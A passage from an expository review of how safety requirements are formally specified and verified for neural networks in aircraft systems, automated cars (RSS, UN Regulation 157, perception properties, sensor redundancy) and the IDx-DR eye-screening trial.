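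Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, formalised two kinds of requirement for the estimator, stability and monotonicity. Because the output is a number and not a label, a stability requirement has to limit how far the number may move. In its usual form, it is

$$\forall x'.\;\; \|x'-x\|\le\varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; |f(x')-f(x)|\le\delta$$

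If the sensor readings change by at most $\varepsilon$, the estimated life changes by at most $\delta$. Monotonicity means that readings that indicate more damage should not lead to a longer estimate, because a bearing is not expected to recover. The estimator also became a benchmark in the annual verification contest. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues listed another type of property for it, an if-then rule that assigns an expected range of outputs to given ranges of inputs.

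Existing verifiers could not efficiently check stability and monotonicity for every possible series of readings, so Kirov, Rollini and colleagues replaced each global property with many local ones, each covering the surroundings of one point in the test data. They combined abstract interpretation, the family of bounding methods that includes interval propagation, with simulations to find counterexamples. They left for future work how well the local properties substitute for the global one. Like Elbit, they accepted a compromise in which the check is exhaustive around each sample but gives no guarantee between samples.

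Unlike Elbit, Collins published the trained networks, example properties and test data (Kirov and Rollini, 2024, *Benchmark*), so outsiders can repeat the checks and look for faults in the properties.

EASA concluded that formal methods can help to meet several of its certification objectives for machine learning, including those on stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools must scale better. This conclusion concerns the methods in general, which the bearing estimator served to demonstrate. Collins also had a commercial interest in these methods. Cofer's (2023) slides on the project list among its goals proposing formal methods as an anticipated way of complying with EASA's objectives and positioning Collins as a leader in the field. Neither EASA nor Collins describes the estimator as in regular use, so it is best classed as a research prototype built on realistic data.

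### Boeing's obstacle and collision networks

Boeing gave several of its experimental networks to outside researchers through Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues checked two of them with a verifier called Venus.

One network classifies objects in images from an approaching aircraft's camera. Boeing trained it on people and ground vehicles and wanted it to report anything else, such as another airplane, as a novel object. It has about 100,000 units and takes colour images of 255 by 255 pixels. The property was local robustness, which requires that the classification stay the same when each pixel changes by at most $\varepsilon$. The verifier Venus checked this for 20 images that the network classified correctly. It proved the property for all 20 at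 $\varepsilon=0.0001$. At 0.001 it proved 6, refuted 2 and ran out of time on 12. At 0.01 it proved none, refuted 10 and left 10 undecided. In one counterexample, the network classified an altered image of a vehicle as a novel object.

The 20 proofs cover very little. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do in such networks, one brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004. The regions of size 0.0001 and 0.001 therefore contain no 8-bit image other than the original. Only the largest region includes changes that an 8-bit camera could record, and Venus proved nothing there. The classifier also had an overall error rate of 30% and a false alarm rate of 20%.

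The other network helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. Its eight inputs are the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of another vehicle, and its output is the probability of a collision. If that probability exceeds 0.75, the system abandons the landing and goes around. The robustness property here bears directly on safety. The output must stay above 0.75 for inputs close to one from a simulated run that ended in a collision, and below 0.75 for inputs close to one from a safe run.

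Venus settled every query in under a second. All 50 safe samples were robust at every size of change tested. Of the 50 collision samples, 48 were robust for small changes and 45 for the largest. All the failures are therefore cases where the system would continue a landing that, according to the property, it should abandon. Kouvaros and colleagues suggest that the larger changes may turn a collision into a situation where landing is safe. That is plausible, because under the property everything near a collision also counts as a collision, but it is a weaker explanation for the two samples that failed even for the smallest changes. The sizes of change are also hard to relate to real sensor errors, because the same number limits the change in position, heading and speed.

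Kouvaros and colleagues checked both networks in isolation. Boeing trained the landing network in a lightweight two-dimensional simulation, and nothing suggests that either network controlled an aircraft.

Boeing has flown a learned system for keeping aircraft apart. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Air Traffic Deconfliction* (Osipychev, Margineantu and Chowdhary, 2023) describes how the system was trained by trial and error in a simplified simulation and demonstrated on a full-scale airplane. Researchers have also used the verifier Marabou to examine a network of this kind. That network had flown in a controlled experiment with two light aircraft that were supposed to stay at least 2,000 metres apart.

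To avoid simulating whole flights, the researchers considered only the instant when the aircraft are exactly 2,000 metres apart. At that instant, the network must command a turn that keeps the distance from shrinking, if the aircraft can turn fast enough. When both aircraft fly at the same speed, trigonometry reduces this to a linear inequality between the commanded turn and the difference in headings, which Marabou can handle. The researchers found violations for every intruder direction they tried. They also specified the expected reaction in six encounters, such as turning away from an intruder approaching head-on. The network could violate the expectation in five of the six. They attributed this to the training simulation, which had probably reached such situations too rarely. The network has flown on real aircraft, but only in a trial, and it failed most of its formal properties.

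### TaxiNet

TaxiNet, the Boeing network that researchers have studied most, keeps an aircraft on the centreline while it taxis. From each image taken by a forward-facing camera on the right wing, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline (the cross-track error, $\mathrm{cte}$) and its angle to the centreline (the heading error, $\mathrm{he}$). A conventional controller uses these estimates to steer.

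Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, wrote it in temporal logic, a notation for statements about how a system behaves over time:

$$\mathbf{G}\,(|\mathrm{cte}|\le 1.5)$$

They also wanted to test starting positions up to 8 metres off the line, from which the aircraft violates this formula at once. For those they used a relaxed version, in which $\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}$ means "at some moment within the first ten seconds":

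$$\mathbf{F}_{[0,10]}\,\mathbf{G}\,(|\mathrm{cte}|\le 1.5)$$

The aircraft must reach the centreline zone within ten seconds and then stay there. Both requirements, like the emergency braking formula, are closed-loop properties stated without reference to pixels.

Fremont and colleagues tested the system in a flight simulator rather than attempting a proof. They ran more than 4,000 simulations of 30 seconds each, varying the starting position, time of day, clouds and rain. Only 55.2% of the runs satisfied the relaxed property, and in 9.1% the aircraft left the runway. They then repeated the failed runs with the aircraft's true position in place of TaxiNet's estimates. All of these runs satisfied the property, so the network had caused the failures, not the controller.

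TaxiNet did poorly in the dim light of early morning and veered off where a crossing runway hid the markings. On clear afternoons, its performance fluctuated. Fremont and colleagues suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the picture after noon. When they switched off shadows in the simulator, the fluctuations disappeared.

The researchers then retrained the network on a wider range of conditions. The best version satisfied the property, a requirement from the manufacturer, in 83% of runs, and the aircraft left the runway in 0.6%. These rates depend on the conditions the researchers chose, which included starting angles of up to 30 degrees off the centreline, so they are not accident rates for ordinary taxiing.

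Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, asked how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway. Boeing supplied wider limits for this purpose, 8 metres from the centreline and 35 degrees of heading. The formula for the distance limit is

$$P_{=?}\,[\,\mathbf{F}\,(|\mathrm{cte}|>8)\,]$$

It is a query for the probability that the error occurs within the period modelled. To calculate this, the researchers replaced the camera and the network with a table of TaxiNet's results on 11,108 images from Boeing. When the aircraft pointed straight ahead, for example, TaxiNet was correct in 67.5% of the images and reported a heading to the left in 30.4%. A program called a probabilistic model checker then combines these rates with a simple model of the controller and the aircraft.

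With the error rates in the table, a modelled aircraft that is perfectly centred and straight receives a needless steering command about 39% of the time. By the second command, the probability of exceeding the heading limit is about 1%. This is partly because the model distinguishes only three headings, so two right turns in a row from straight ahead count as a violation.

A more worrying simplification, which works in the other direction, is that the model treats errors in successive images as independent. But the shadows that Fremont and colleagues discovered last for hours, so a network misled by them once will probably be misled again a moment later. Repeated errors to the same side are what push an aircraft off a taxiway. Păsăreanu and colleagues acknowledge that their result depends on the images being independent and representative.

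They also tried a runtime check that rejects an image if the network's internal values match patterns that earlier analysis had linked to large errors. After several rejections in a row, the system aborts. About 82% of the images passed, and on those, TaxiNet's accuracy rose from 70% to 76% for heading and from 62% to 66% for position. The check lowered the calculated probability of leaving the taxiway, but it enforces no rule about the aircraft's position, since it can only infer, without certainty, that an estimate is wrong.

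A proof in the strict sense exists for a much smaller network that performs the same task with images of 8 by 16 pixels. In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021), Sydney Katz (not the Guy Katz of Reluplex), Corso and colleagues placed another network in front of it, an approach Refaeli and colleagues later used for blur. The added network generates a runway image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers for visual variation, so the combined network has four inputs instead of 128 pixels.

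They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, computed the range of steering commands the controller could give in each, and worked out which cells the aircraft could reach next. The controller provably keeps the aircraft on the runway from any starting position on it if the heading error is reasonably small. If the error is within 10 degrees, the controller also brings the aircraft close to the centre within 16 seconds. The cells without a proof are mostly those where the aircraft is near the edge and pointing outwards, and there may not be time for any controller to correct its course.

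The guarantee holds for images that the generator can produce. The generator's training images came from one 200-metre stretch of runway in a simulator, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. They measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one, which shows where the generator fails to reproduce its training data but not which conditions that data lacks. The proof therefore does not cover the lighting conditions that caused many of TaxiNet's failures. The task is still used as a research benchmark, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) also addresses the problem of making generated runway images match real ones.

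### From demonstration to certification

At NASA's Ames Research Center, Boeing has since tested an automated taxiing system that would steer an airplane from the gate to the runway while the pilots monitor it constantly (Boeing, 2025). Warwick's *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* describes demonstrations there on a Cessna Caravan and calls the machine learning systems experimental. Neither account mentions TaxiNet, so the results above may not apply to the system Boeing tested.

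Boeing ran the demonstrations in a project with EASA to establish what regulators should require of safety-related AI, so the rules for certifying such a network were still being developed. The industry's planned standard for machine learning in aviation was also unfinished in September 2025, according to *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm*. None of the published accounts of the networks in this section reports that a network was certified. The latest account is from September 2026.

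One proposed way around the difficulty is to certify the software around the network rather than the network itself. Cofer's *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* presents a demonstration by Collins in which independent monitors check a neural taxiing system and keep the aircraft safe when the network makes mistakes. The design follows an existing standard for bounding the behaviour of complex aircraft functions. The formal requirements apply to conventional components, which engineers already know how to verify. The monitors still need a source for the aircraft's position other than the network.

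## What has been specified for automated cars, and does it reach perception?

An automated car has to identify what is around it using cameras and other sensors (perception), then decide how to drive (planning). There are formulas for planning that are precise enough to prove theorems about, and a United Nations regulation contains similar ones. For perception, researchers have mostly had to specify properties other than the ones they wanted.

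### The safe following distance

The best-known formal model of driving is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), from the driver-assistance company Mobileye. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) introduced RSS as a requirement that engineers could prove, because demonstrating safety statistically would take too much driving. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. If society would accept automated cars only when they were a thousand times safer, a company would need about a billion hours of driving, or 30 billion miles, to demonstrate that they were, and it would have to start again after any change to the planning software.

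Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) requires that the car never cause an accident. It can't require that the car never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a busy motorway cannot stop neighbouring cars from swerving into it. RSS builds this requirement from five rules: don't hit anyone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on right of way, take care where the view is limited, and avoid any accident you can avoid without causing another.

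The rule about hitting someone from behind becomes a minimum distance, calculated for the worst case. The car in front, at speed $v_f$, suddenly brakes at $b_{\max}$, the hardest braking that the model allows for. It stops after $v_f^2/(2b_{\max})$. The car behind, at speed $v_r$, needs a response time $\rho$, during which it may still be accelerating at $a$. It then brakes at $b_{\min}$, the gentlest braking it is allowed to use. The gap has to cover the difference between the two stopping distances:

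$$d_{\min}=\max\Big\{0,\;\; v_r\rho+\tfrac12 a\rho^2+\frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{\min}}-\frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\Big\}$$

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the rear car brakes more gently. After the two speeds become equal, the front car is slower, and the gap shrinks until both cars have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s² and stops after $400/16=25$ m. The rear car covers 10.25 m while it responds and reaches 21 m/s, then needs another $441/8\approx 55.1$ m to stop. The minimum distance is $10.25+55.1-25\approx 40$ m.

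Most of this distance comes from the difference in braking. If the rear car also had to brake at 8 m/s², 13 m would be enough. If the front car could stop instantly, the distance would rise to 65 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values because assuming harder braking by the front car makes the proof cover more real situations, but also requires larger gaps, until traffic no longer flows.

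A minimum distance prevents collisions only if the car reacts when the gap becomes too small, so RSS also prescribes a "proper response". During the response time the car may do anything within its acceleration limit, and after that it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A car that follows this rule never hits the car in front at any point in the drive, provided the car in front doesn't brake harder than $b_{\max}$ or reverse. The proof of this closed-loop property is by induction. When the gap becomes unsafe, it is still just large enough for the response to prevent a collision. The car then either recovers a safe gap or stops, and the same argument applies the next time the gap becomes unsafe.

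With several cars nearby, RSS computes a separate limit on its own car's acceleration for each of them and applies the lowest. This works only because every limit is a maximum, so obeying the lowest satisfies them all. If the car also had to speed up whenever another approached fast from behind, the two requirements could conflict, and the proof would have to consider all the vehicles together.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for motion along the lane in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software decisions with continuous movement. The safety proof also applies to Python code generated from the model, which can run in a simulator. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS consists of equations of motion and never states its rules in logic, so nobody can derive their consequences. This objection does not apply to the distance formula, which gives a definite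 answer for any two cars, but it is stronger against the idea that the five rules together fully specify responsible driving.

RSS does not depend on how the planner works. A neural network could propose an acceleration, and a few lines of ordinary code could reduce it to the RSS limit. This runtime check would not require proving anything about the network.

### The formulas in UN Regulation 157

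Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive the car without the driver's input on roads that have separated carriageways and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original version allowed speeds up to 60 km/h, while the current 01 series of amendments, published as *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), allows up to 130 km/h.

Its most precise requirement concerns a slower car that cuts in. The system must avoid a collision if the other car keeps its speed, if its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and if

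$$\mathrm{TTC}>\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\cdot 6\ \text{m/s}^2}+0.35\ \text{s}$$

Here $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed, and TTC, the time to collision, is the gap divided by $v_{\text{rel}}$. TTC is measured when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m past the lane marking, which is also when the 0.72 seconds end.

Multiplying both sides by $v_{\text{rel}}$ turns the rule into a distance, $v_{\text{rel}}^2/12+0.35\,v_{\text{rel}}$. This is the distance a car needs to lose the difference in speed by braking at 6 m/s² after a delay of 0.35 seconds. If the system's car is 10 m/s (36 km/h) faster than the car cutting in, the limit is $0.83+0.35=1.18$ seconds, or 11.8 m. At that speed difference, the system breaks the rule if it hits a car that cuts in 12 m ahead. If the car cuts in 11 m ahead, the rule no longer applies, although the system must still try to limit the harm.

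At speeds up to 60 km/h, the regulation sets a minimum time gap to the car ahead that grows with speed. At 60 km/h it is 1.6 seconds, or 26.7 m for a passenger car. Above 60 km/h, national traffic rules apply. Unlike the RSS distance, the regulation's minimum gap depends only on the following car's own speed, but a separate clause requires the system to avoid hitting a car ahead that brakes fully.

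An annex offers two models of a competent and careful driver that manufacturers and inspectors can use to decide which collisions are preventable. One of them contains nearly the same formula as RSS, with a response time of 0.75 seconds, comfortable braking of 4 m/s², braking of 7 m/s² by the car in front and a final gap of 2 m. For two cars at 20 m/s it gives $15+50-28.6+2\approx 38$ m, close to the RSS example. But the annex uses this distance only to simulate when a good driver would start to brake, and the system doesn't have to keep it.

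The regulation also sets a minimum forward detection range for the sensors. The table compares this range with the distance a car needs to stop when braking at 5 m/s², the deceleration on which the regulation bases its higher range values.

| Maximum speed | Required forward range | Braking distance at 5 m/s² | Time left to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 km/h | 46 m | 28 m | 1.1 s |
| 80 km/h | 60 m | 49 m | 0.5 s |
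| 100 km/h | 90 m | 77 m | 0.5 s |
| 130 km/h | 150 m | 130 m | 0.5 s |

At higher speeds, a system that only just meets the requirement has about half a second between detecting a stationary obstacle and having to brake. The sensors must also cover the full width of the neighbouring lanes.

Although these numbers are exact, the regulation defines the detection range as the distance at which the system can "reliably recognise a target", and it does not define "reliably" by a rate of missed targets. The manufacturer declares a range, and inspectors check in track tests that the system detects a road user at that distance or farther. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the system must also avoid hitting an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at no more than 5 km/h and would be struck near the middle of the car's front.

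The cut-in rule covers every cut-in that meets its conditions, as a safety property should. The evidence for compliance, however, is the manufacturer's safety documentation, spot checks, and drives on tracks and public roads, and the regulation does not require a proof.

Supplements continue to change the regulation's text. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* summarizes one from 2025, listing changes to start-up terminology and lane-change provisions but none to the cut-in rule. The next batch of supplements goes to a vote in March 2027.

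### What IEEE 2846 adds

RSS and Regulation 157 both depend on assumptions about other drivers, such as how hard the car in front can brake. In 2022, the engineers' association IEEE published a standard for these assumptions, IEEE 2846. According to IEEE, the standard lists the foreseeable behaviours of other road users that developers must consider for a set of traffic scenarios when they build a safety model. A 2025 amendment added more scenarios and types of road user.

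IEEE 2846 does not set a distance that a car must keep. A 2024 companion document describes ways to choose values for the assumptions, and it warns that following it does not guarantee a safe system. Two companies could therefore both assume that the car in front may brake suddenly but choose different limits for how hard it can brake. In the RSS example, lowering that limit from 8 m/s² to 6 m/s² reduces the required gap from 40 m to 32 m.

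A status report, IEEE (2022), lists working group officers from Intel (then Mobileye's owner), Waymo and Uber, all companies with a stake in the result. That is normal for an industry standard, and it may help explain why the group agreed on which questions to ask but did not set the numbers.

### Which cars follow these rules

The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties that apply Regulation 157, including the European Union, Japan and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or China. Where it applies, the regulation is binding for cars with what the industry calls Level 3 automation. At Level 3, the car drives itself under limited conditions, and the driver may look away but must take over on request. At Level 2, the driver must watch the road constantly and remains responsible.

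By late 2026, Mercedes and BMW, which had pioneered Level 3 in Europe, were giving it up, at least for now. Mercedes won German approval for its Drive Pilot at the end of 2021, the first for a production system of this kind, according to the Chinese news report *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (凤凰网, 2026). Drive Pilot worked only in slow motorway traffic, by day, in good weather and on mapped roads. Mercedes left it out of the new S-Class in January 2026 and out of the revised EQS, and now offers a Level 2 system that also handles city streets. BMW dropped its Level 3 system from the facelifted 7 Series because of weak demand (Padeanu, 2026, *BMW Admits People Aren't Interested In Level 3 Autonomous Driving*). Stellantis shelved its system before selling it, according to 凤凰网. *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, in the German trade magazine Autohaus, also describes Mercedes and BMW as leaving Level 3 for now.

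Cars that Mercedes and BMW have already sold with these systems are presumably still on the road, so the regulation's formulas apply to vehicles in service. But both makers have returned to Level 2, so the regulation does not cover their new models, even though the new systems do more of the driving. More ambitious systems may also fall outside it, because a 2026 proposal described by GlobalAutoRegs would exempt lane keeping systems approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving.

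It is harder to establish whether any car in service enforces RSS. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't name a production car that does, and neither do the two later works on RSS's logic. A manufacturer could build RSS into its software without publishing the parameters, which would leave outsiders with no formula to check. IEEE 2846 applies to the development process, so you can't tell from a car's behaviour on the road whether its maker followed the standard.

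### Why "detect every pedestrian" has no formula

The obvious safety property for a perception network $f$ would be

$$\forall x.\;\; \mathrm{pedestrian}(x)\Rightarrow \mathrm{reported}(f(x))$$

Software can easily check the right-hand side, which is whether the network has reported a pedestrian. But nobody can write down the condition on the left, $\mathrm{pedestrian}(x)$, any more than the one for pictures of dogs. For a colour camera with 1920 by 1080 pixels, $x$ is a list of about six million numbers, and $\mathrm{pedestrian}(x)$ has to be true for exactly those lists that show a pedestrian. They include a child half hidden by a parked van and a man carrying a mattress, but not a poster of a footballer or a reflection in a shop window.

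People can label only a finite number of images. If $\mathrm{pedestrian}(x)$ means "labellers marked a pedestrian in this image", the formula is precise but covers only the labelled images, so it amounts to a test set.

A specification can also describe the world instead of the image, by requiring that the system report a person if one is standing within 46 m of the car. This requirement is either met or not on any given occasion, but proving that it always holds would require a model of how every person, in any clothing, posture and light, appears in the image. Elbit's engineers had a similar model for distant wildfires in the sensor manufacturer's blur function, but no such function exists for pedestrians.

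Researchers have therefore looked for properties that say something useful about perception without defining a pedestrian.

### Objects that vanish between frames

A detector's output is much easier to describe than its input. For each video frame, it produces a short list of boxes, each with a label, a position and usually a confidence score. In *Formalizing and Evaluating Requirements of Perception Systems for Automated Vehicles*, Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and colleagues (2022) developed a logic for these lists, Spatio-Temporal Perception Logic, which combines statements about where objects are with statements about how they change over time.

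A requirement of this type, in simplified notation, is

$$\mathbf{G}\;\forall o.\;\big(\mathrm{ped}(o)\wedge\mathrm{inner}(o)\big)\Rightarrow\mathbf{X}\,\exists o'.\;\big(\mathrm{ped}(o')\wedge\mathrm{overlap}(o,o')\ge 0.5\big)$$

At all times ($\mathbf{G}$), if the detector has labelled a box as a pedestrian and the box is not at the edge of the picture, the next frame ($\mathbf{X}$) must contain a pedestrian box that overlaps it by at least half. At ten frames per second, someone walking moves about 14 cm between frames, so a box that disappears in the middle of the picture suggests a mistake.

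Hekmatnejad and colleagues stress that some basic checks need no human labels of what was really there, so engineers can search long recordings for inconsistencies. For part of the logic, they showed that the computing time stays manageable (polynomial in the size of the problem). The checks run offline on recorded data, so they help engineers find faults but do not stop a car from acting on one. The specifications show what the logic can express, but they do not establish the safety of any car in service.

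The formula can catch detections that flicker between frames, but it tests their consistency rather than their correctness. A pedestrian who steps behind a van violates it even though the detector made no error. More seriously, if the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame, that pedestrian never appears as $o$, so the formula still holds.

### Changes that people tolerate

Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, specified that a change to an image shouldn't affect a network's judgement if it doesn't affect a person's. To make this checkable, they measured how much an image can change before people's judgement is affected.

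The researchers started from a checklist of hazards for computer vision and selected eight kinds of change, including blur, frost, brightness and random noise. They measured the amount of change by a number $\Delta_v$, calculated from existing measures of perceived image quality. It is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the picture, and it approaches 1 as the picture becomes unrecognisable. About 2,000 participants saw each photograph for a fifth of a second and decided whether it showed a car. For each kind of change, five people judged each of 1,000 altered images and their originals. The tolerated limit $t$ is the value of $\Delta_v$ at which people's accuracy drops significantly. It was 0.84 for frost and 0.91 for noise, but only 0.48 for shifts in colour.

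The requirement compares the network's accuracy on two sets of images:

$$\mathrm{accuracy}\big(f,\ \text{altered images with } \Delta_v\le t\big)\;\ge\;\mathrm{accuracy}\big(f,\ \text{original images}\big)$$

A second version, which needs no correct labels, requires the network's labels for altered images to match its labels for the originals about as often as they do when the alterations are tiny.

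This requirement clearly improves on a limit on the change per pixel, because car cameras do encounter frost and blur. But it concerns averages, so in the terms used for the aircraft systems it is an acceptance threshold written as a formula. Hu and colleagues give the example of a classifier that passes while getting one in three originals and one in three altered images right. A network can also miss a particular car under light frost and still comply, as long as its results on other images offset the mistake.

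The researchers applied the test to 13 publicly known image classifiers and describe the result for one, ResNet50, under random noise. Over 200 sampled batches of 50 images, accuracy fell by 0.45 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.61. They concluded that ResNet50 does not satisfy the requirement.

The numbers do not establish that conclusion, because a fall of 0.45 points with an error of 0.61 is compatible with no fall. The network passes the test only if the data show with 95% confidence that accuracy has not dropped, so a network that did exactly as well on altered images as on originals would fail about 95% of the time. Such a strict test may be appropriate for a safety component, but failing it means only that nobody has demonstrated compliance, not that noise makes the network worse.

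The 13 classifiers sort general photographs into categories, and none comes from a car. The human limits apply only to the task and type of image that the participants saw. For smaller, coarser photographs, the limit for frost was 0.61 instead of 0.84. A carmaker would have to repeat the experiment with images of pedestrians from its own cameras, and perhaps show each image for longer than a fifth of a second, since drivers can usually look more than once.

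### Small pixel changes and missed detections

Local robustness applies directly to a network that recognises traffic signs. A detector also has to locate objects, so the property also requires the bounding box in the altered image to overlap sufficiently with the original one.

The closest case with published numbers is Boeing's experimental classifier for people and ground vehicles. The verifier proved nothing about changes that an ordinary camera could record, and a 1920-by-1080 image has about 32 times as many pixels as the images in that test. Even a successful proof would not rule out the main worry, that the detector misses the pedestrian even in the unaltered image.

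A bound on missed detections addresses the worry directly. It might require that

$$\Pr\big[\text{no report within } 0.5\ \text{s}\;\big|\;\text{pedestrian within } 46\ \text{m}\big]\le p$$

This needs no formula for what a pedestrian looks like, because people can decide afterwards whether one was there. Someone must still decide which pedestrians count and in what weather, and the probability refers to future traffic, which engineers can only sample. By the same statistical bound as for the heating valve, showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million independent encounters without a miss, and thirty frames of the same pedestrian count as one encounter.

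Such a bound is an acceptance threshold, and a company that follows ISO/PAS 8800, the industry's specification for AI in road vehicles, still has to choose and justify its own value of $p$. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues suggest tying the threshold to driving, with stricter limits on sensing errors that could make the car's next action unsafe than on those that only make the ride less comfortable. Mistaking a bus 30 m ahead for a lorry, for example, doesn't make the car any less able to brake.

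### What the driving rules take for granted

The RSS distance depends on two speeds, and a car compares it with a measured gap. All three numbers come from perception. Some errors in them are easy to allow for, because an engineer who knows the largest possible error can add a margin and the proof remains valid. In the earlier example, the safe distance rises from 40 m to 51 m if the car in front is travelling at 15 m/s when the sensors report 20. If the sensors instead detect the braking half a second late, the response time doubles to one second and the distance rises from 40 m to 56 m.

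No margin covers an object that is missing altogether. Let $O$ be the set of relevant road users and $\hat O$ the set that the perception system reports. A runtime check based on RSS can ensure a proper response to

$$\text{every } o\in\hat O,\qquad\text{while safety depends on}\qquad \text{every } o\in O.$$

The guarantee carries over only if everything relevant in $O$ is also in $\hat O$, with roughly the right position and speed. This is the "detect every pedestrian" requirement again, extended to cars, cyclists and fallen cargo. If a car is missing from $\hat O$, the check computes no distance for it and permits the automated car to accelerate fully towards it. Objects that exist only in $\hat O$ make the automated car brake unnecessarily.

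Regulation 157 is different in this respect, because its rules are about $O$. If a real car cuts in under the stated conditions and the system hits it, the system has broken the rule, whether the cause was a planning error or a failure to detect the car. The same is true of the pedestrian rule. So the regulation covers perception, but only through tests of the whole car. The formulas that have been proved take the list of objects as given, and those that include perception have been checked only on samples.

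### Whether redundant sensors close the gap

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object, for example one using cameras and another using radar. They argue that a car with this design can meet the target of one fatality per billion hours after validation on about 100,000 hours of recorded driving. Sensing is also easier to validate than planning because the recordings don't depend much on what the car does. Engineers can test a retrained network on the same recordings instead of driving the distance again.

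The numbers fit together if the subsystems really are independent. Treat each hour as one trial, and suppose each subsystem has a dangerous miss in one hour out of about 32,000. Both then fail in the same hour with probability

$$\Big(\frac{1}{32{,}000}\Big)^2\approx\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

One subsystem must run for about 95,000 hours without a dangerous miss to show with 95% confidence that it is this good. That is close to the proposed 100,000 hours, which is more than eleven years of continuous recording. A large company could collect this much data with a fleet.

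Multiplying the failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose that in 1% of the hours when the cameras miss something dangerous, the radar misses it too, perhaps because of heavy rain or an object absent from both networks' training data. The joint failure rate is then about one in 3.2 million hours, more than 300 times the budget. The system stays within budget only if the radar fails in no more than about one in 32,000 of the hours in which the cameras fail.

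The recordings also cannot show that the failures are this independent. To argue against testing by mileage, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a system with an accident probability of $p$ per hour has at least a 13% chance ($e^{-2}$) of completing $1/p$ hours without an accident. The same result applies to joint sensor failures. Two subsystems that fail together once in 100,000 hours, which is 10,000 times too often, could easily get through the whole data set without a joint failure. Directly measuring a joint rate of one in a billion would require the billion hours that the argument was supposed to avoid.

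Glare blinds a camera but doesn't affect radar, while radar has trouble with objects that reflect little of its signal but that a camera detects easily. These differences are a good reason to expect fewer joint failures, and a car with both sensors is very likely safer than a car with one, but they don't justify a figure as small as one in 32,000. Adding more sensors doesn't help much either. The Level 2 system in the new S-Class has up to 27, but ten are cameras, and fog impairs all ten at once.

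Regulation 157 includes a version of the redundancy requirement, under which a single perception malfunction should not lead to a hazardous event. The manufacturer has to describe its design and satisfy the inspectors that the design is safe, but the regulation sets no maximum failure rate and no test of whether two sensors fail independently.

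## What has been specified for medical devices that use machine learning?

Required detection rates, which UN Regulation 157 lacks, are routine in medicine because a clinical trial of a diagnostic test needs a target before it starts. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used such a trial to authorise a machine learning system that reads images.

### A required detection rate for eye disease

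IDx-DR screens for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. In April 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a family doctor's practice take two photographs of each eye. Within seconds the software reports whether it has detected more than mild disease, or that the photographs are too poor to tell. Most of its parts are neural networks that each detect one kind of damage, such as bleeding, and a separately trained algorithm combines their results. According to *A Roadmap for National Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Croatia*, the product is now called LumineticsCore.

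Nobody has a formula for which photographs show a diseased retina. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, therefore set targets for two rates:

$$\text{sensitivity}=\Pr[\text{detected}\mid\text{disease}],\qquad \text{specificity}=\Pr[\text{not detected}\mid\text{no disease}]$$

"Disease" here means the majority verdict of three expert readers, who worked from wider, stereoscopic photographs that the software did not receive. The manufacturer, IDx, funded the trial and took the FDA's advice on its targets. An outside firm locked the software before the trial and held the results until the data were final.

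| Measure | Target | Rate the trial had to rule out | Measured rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85% | 75% | 87.2% | 81.8–91.2% |
| Specificity | 82.5% | 77.5% | 90.7% | 88.3–92.7% |

The trial enrolled 900 people at ten practices, and 819 had usable results. The software correctly identified 173 of the 198 people with the disease and 556 of the 621 without it. The percentages in the table differ slightly from these fractions because they include statistical adjustments, one of which accounts for the trial deliberately recruiting people with very high blood sugar.

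The system's measured rates exceeded its targets, as Abràmoff and colleagues report, but the statistical test that decided the trial's success only had to rule out the lower rates in the third column. The specificity result also supports the higher target, because its whole confidence interval lies above 82.5%. The confidence interval for sensitivity reaches down to 81.8%, so the trial showed with high confidence that the software finds more than three quarters of cases, but not that it finds more than 85%.

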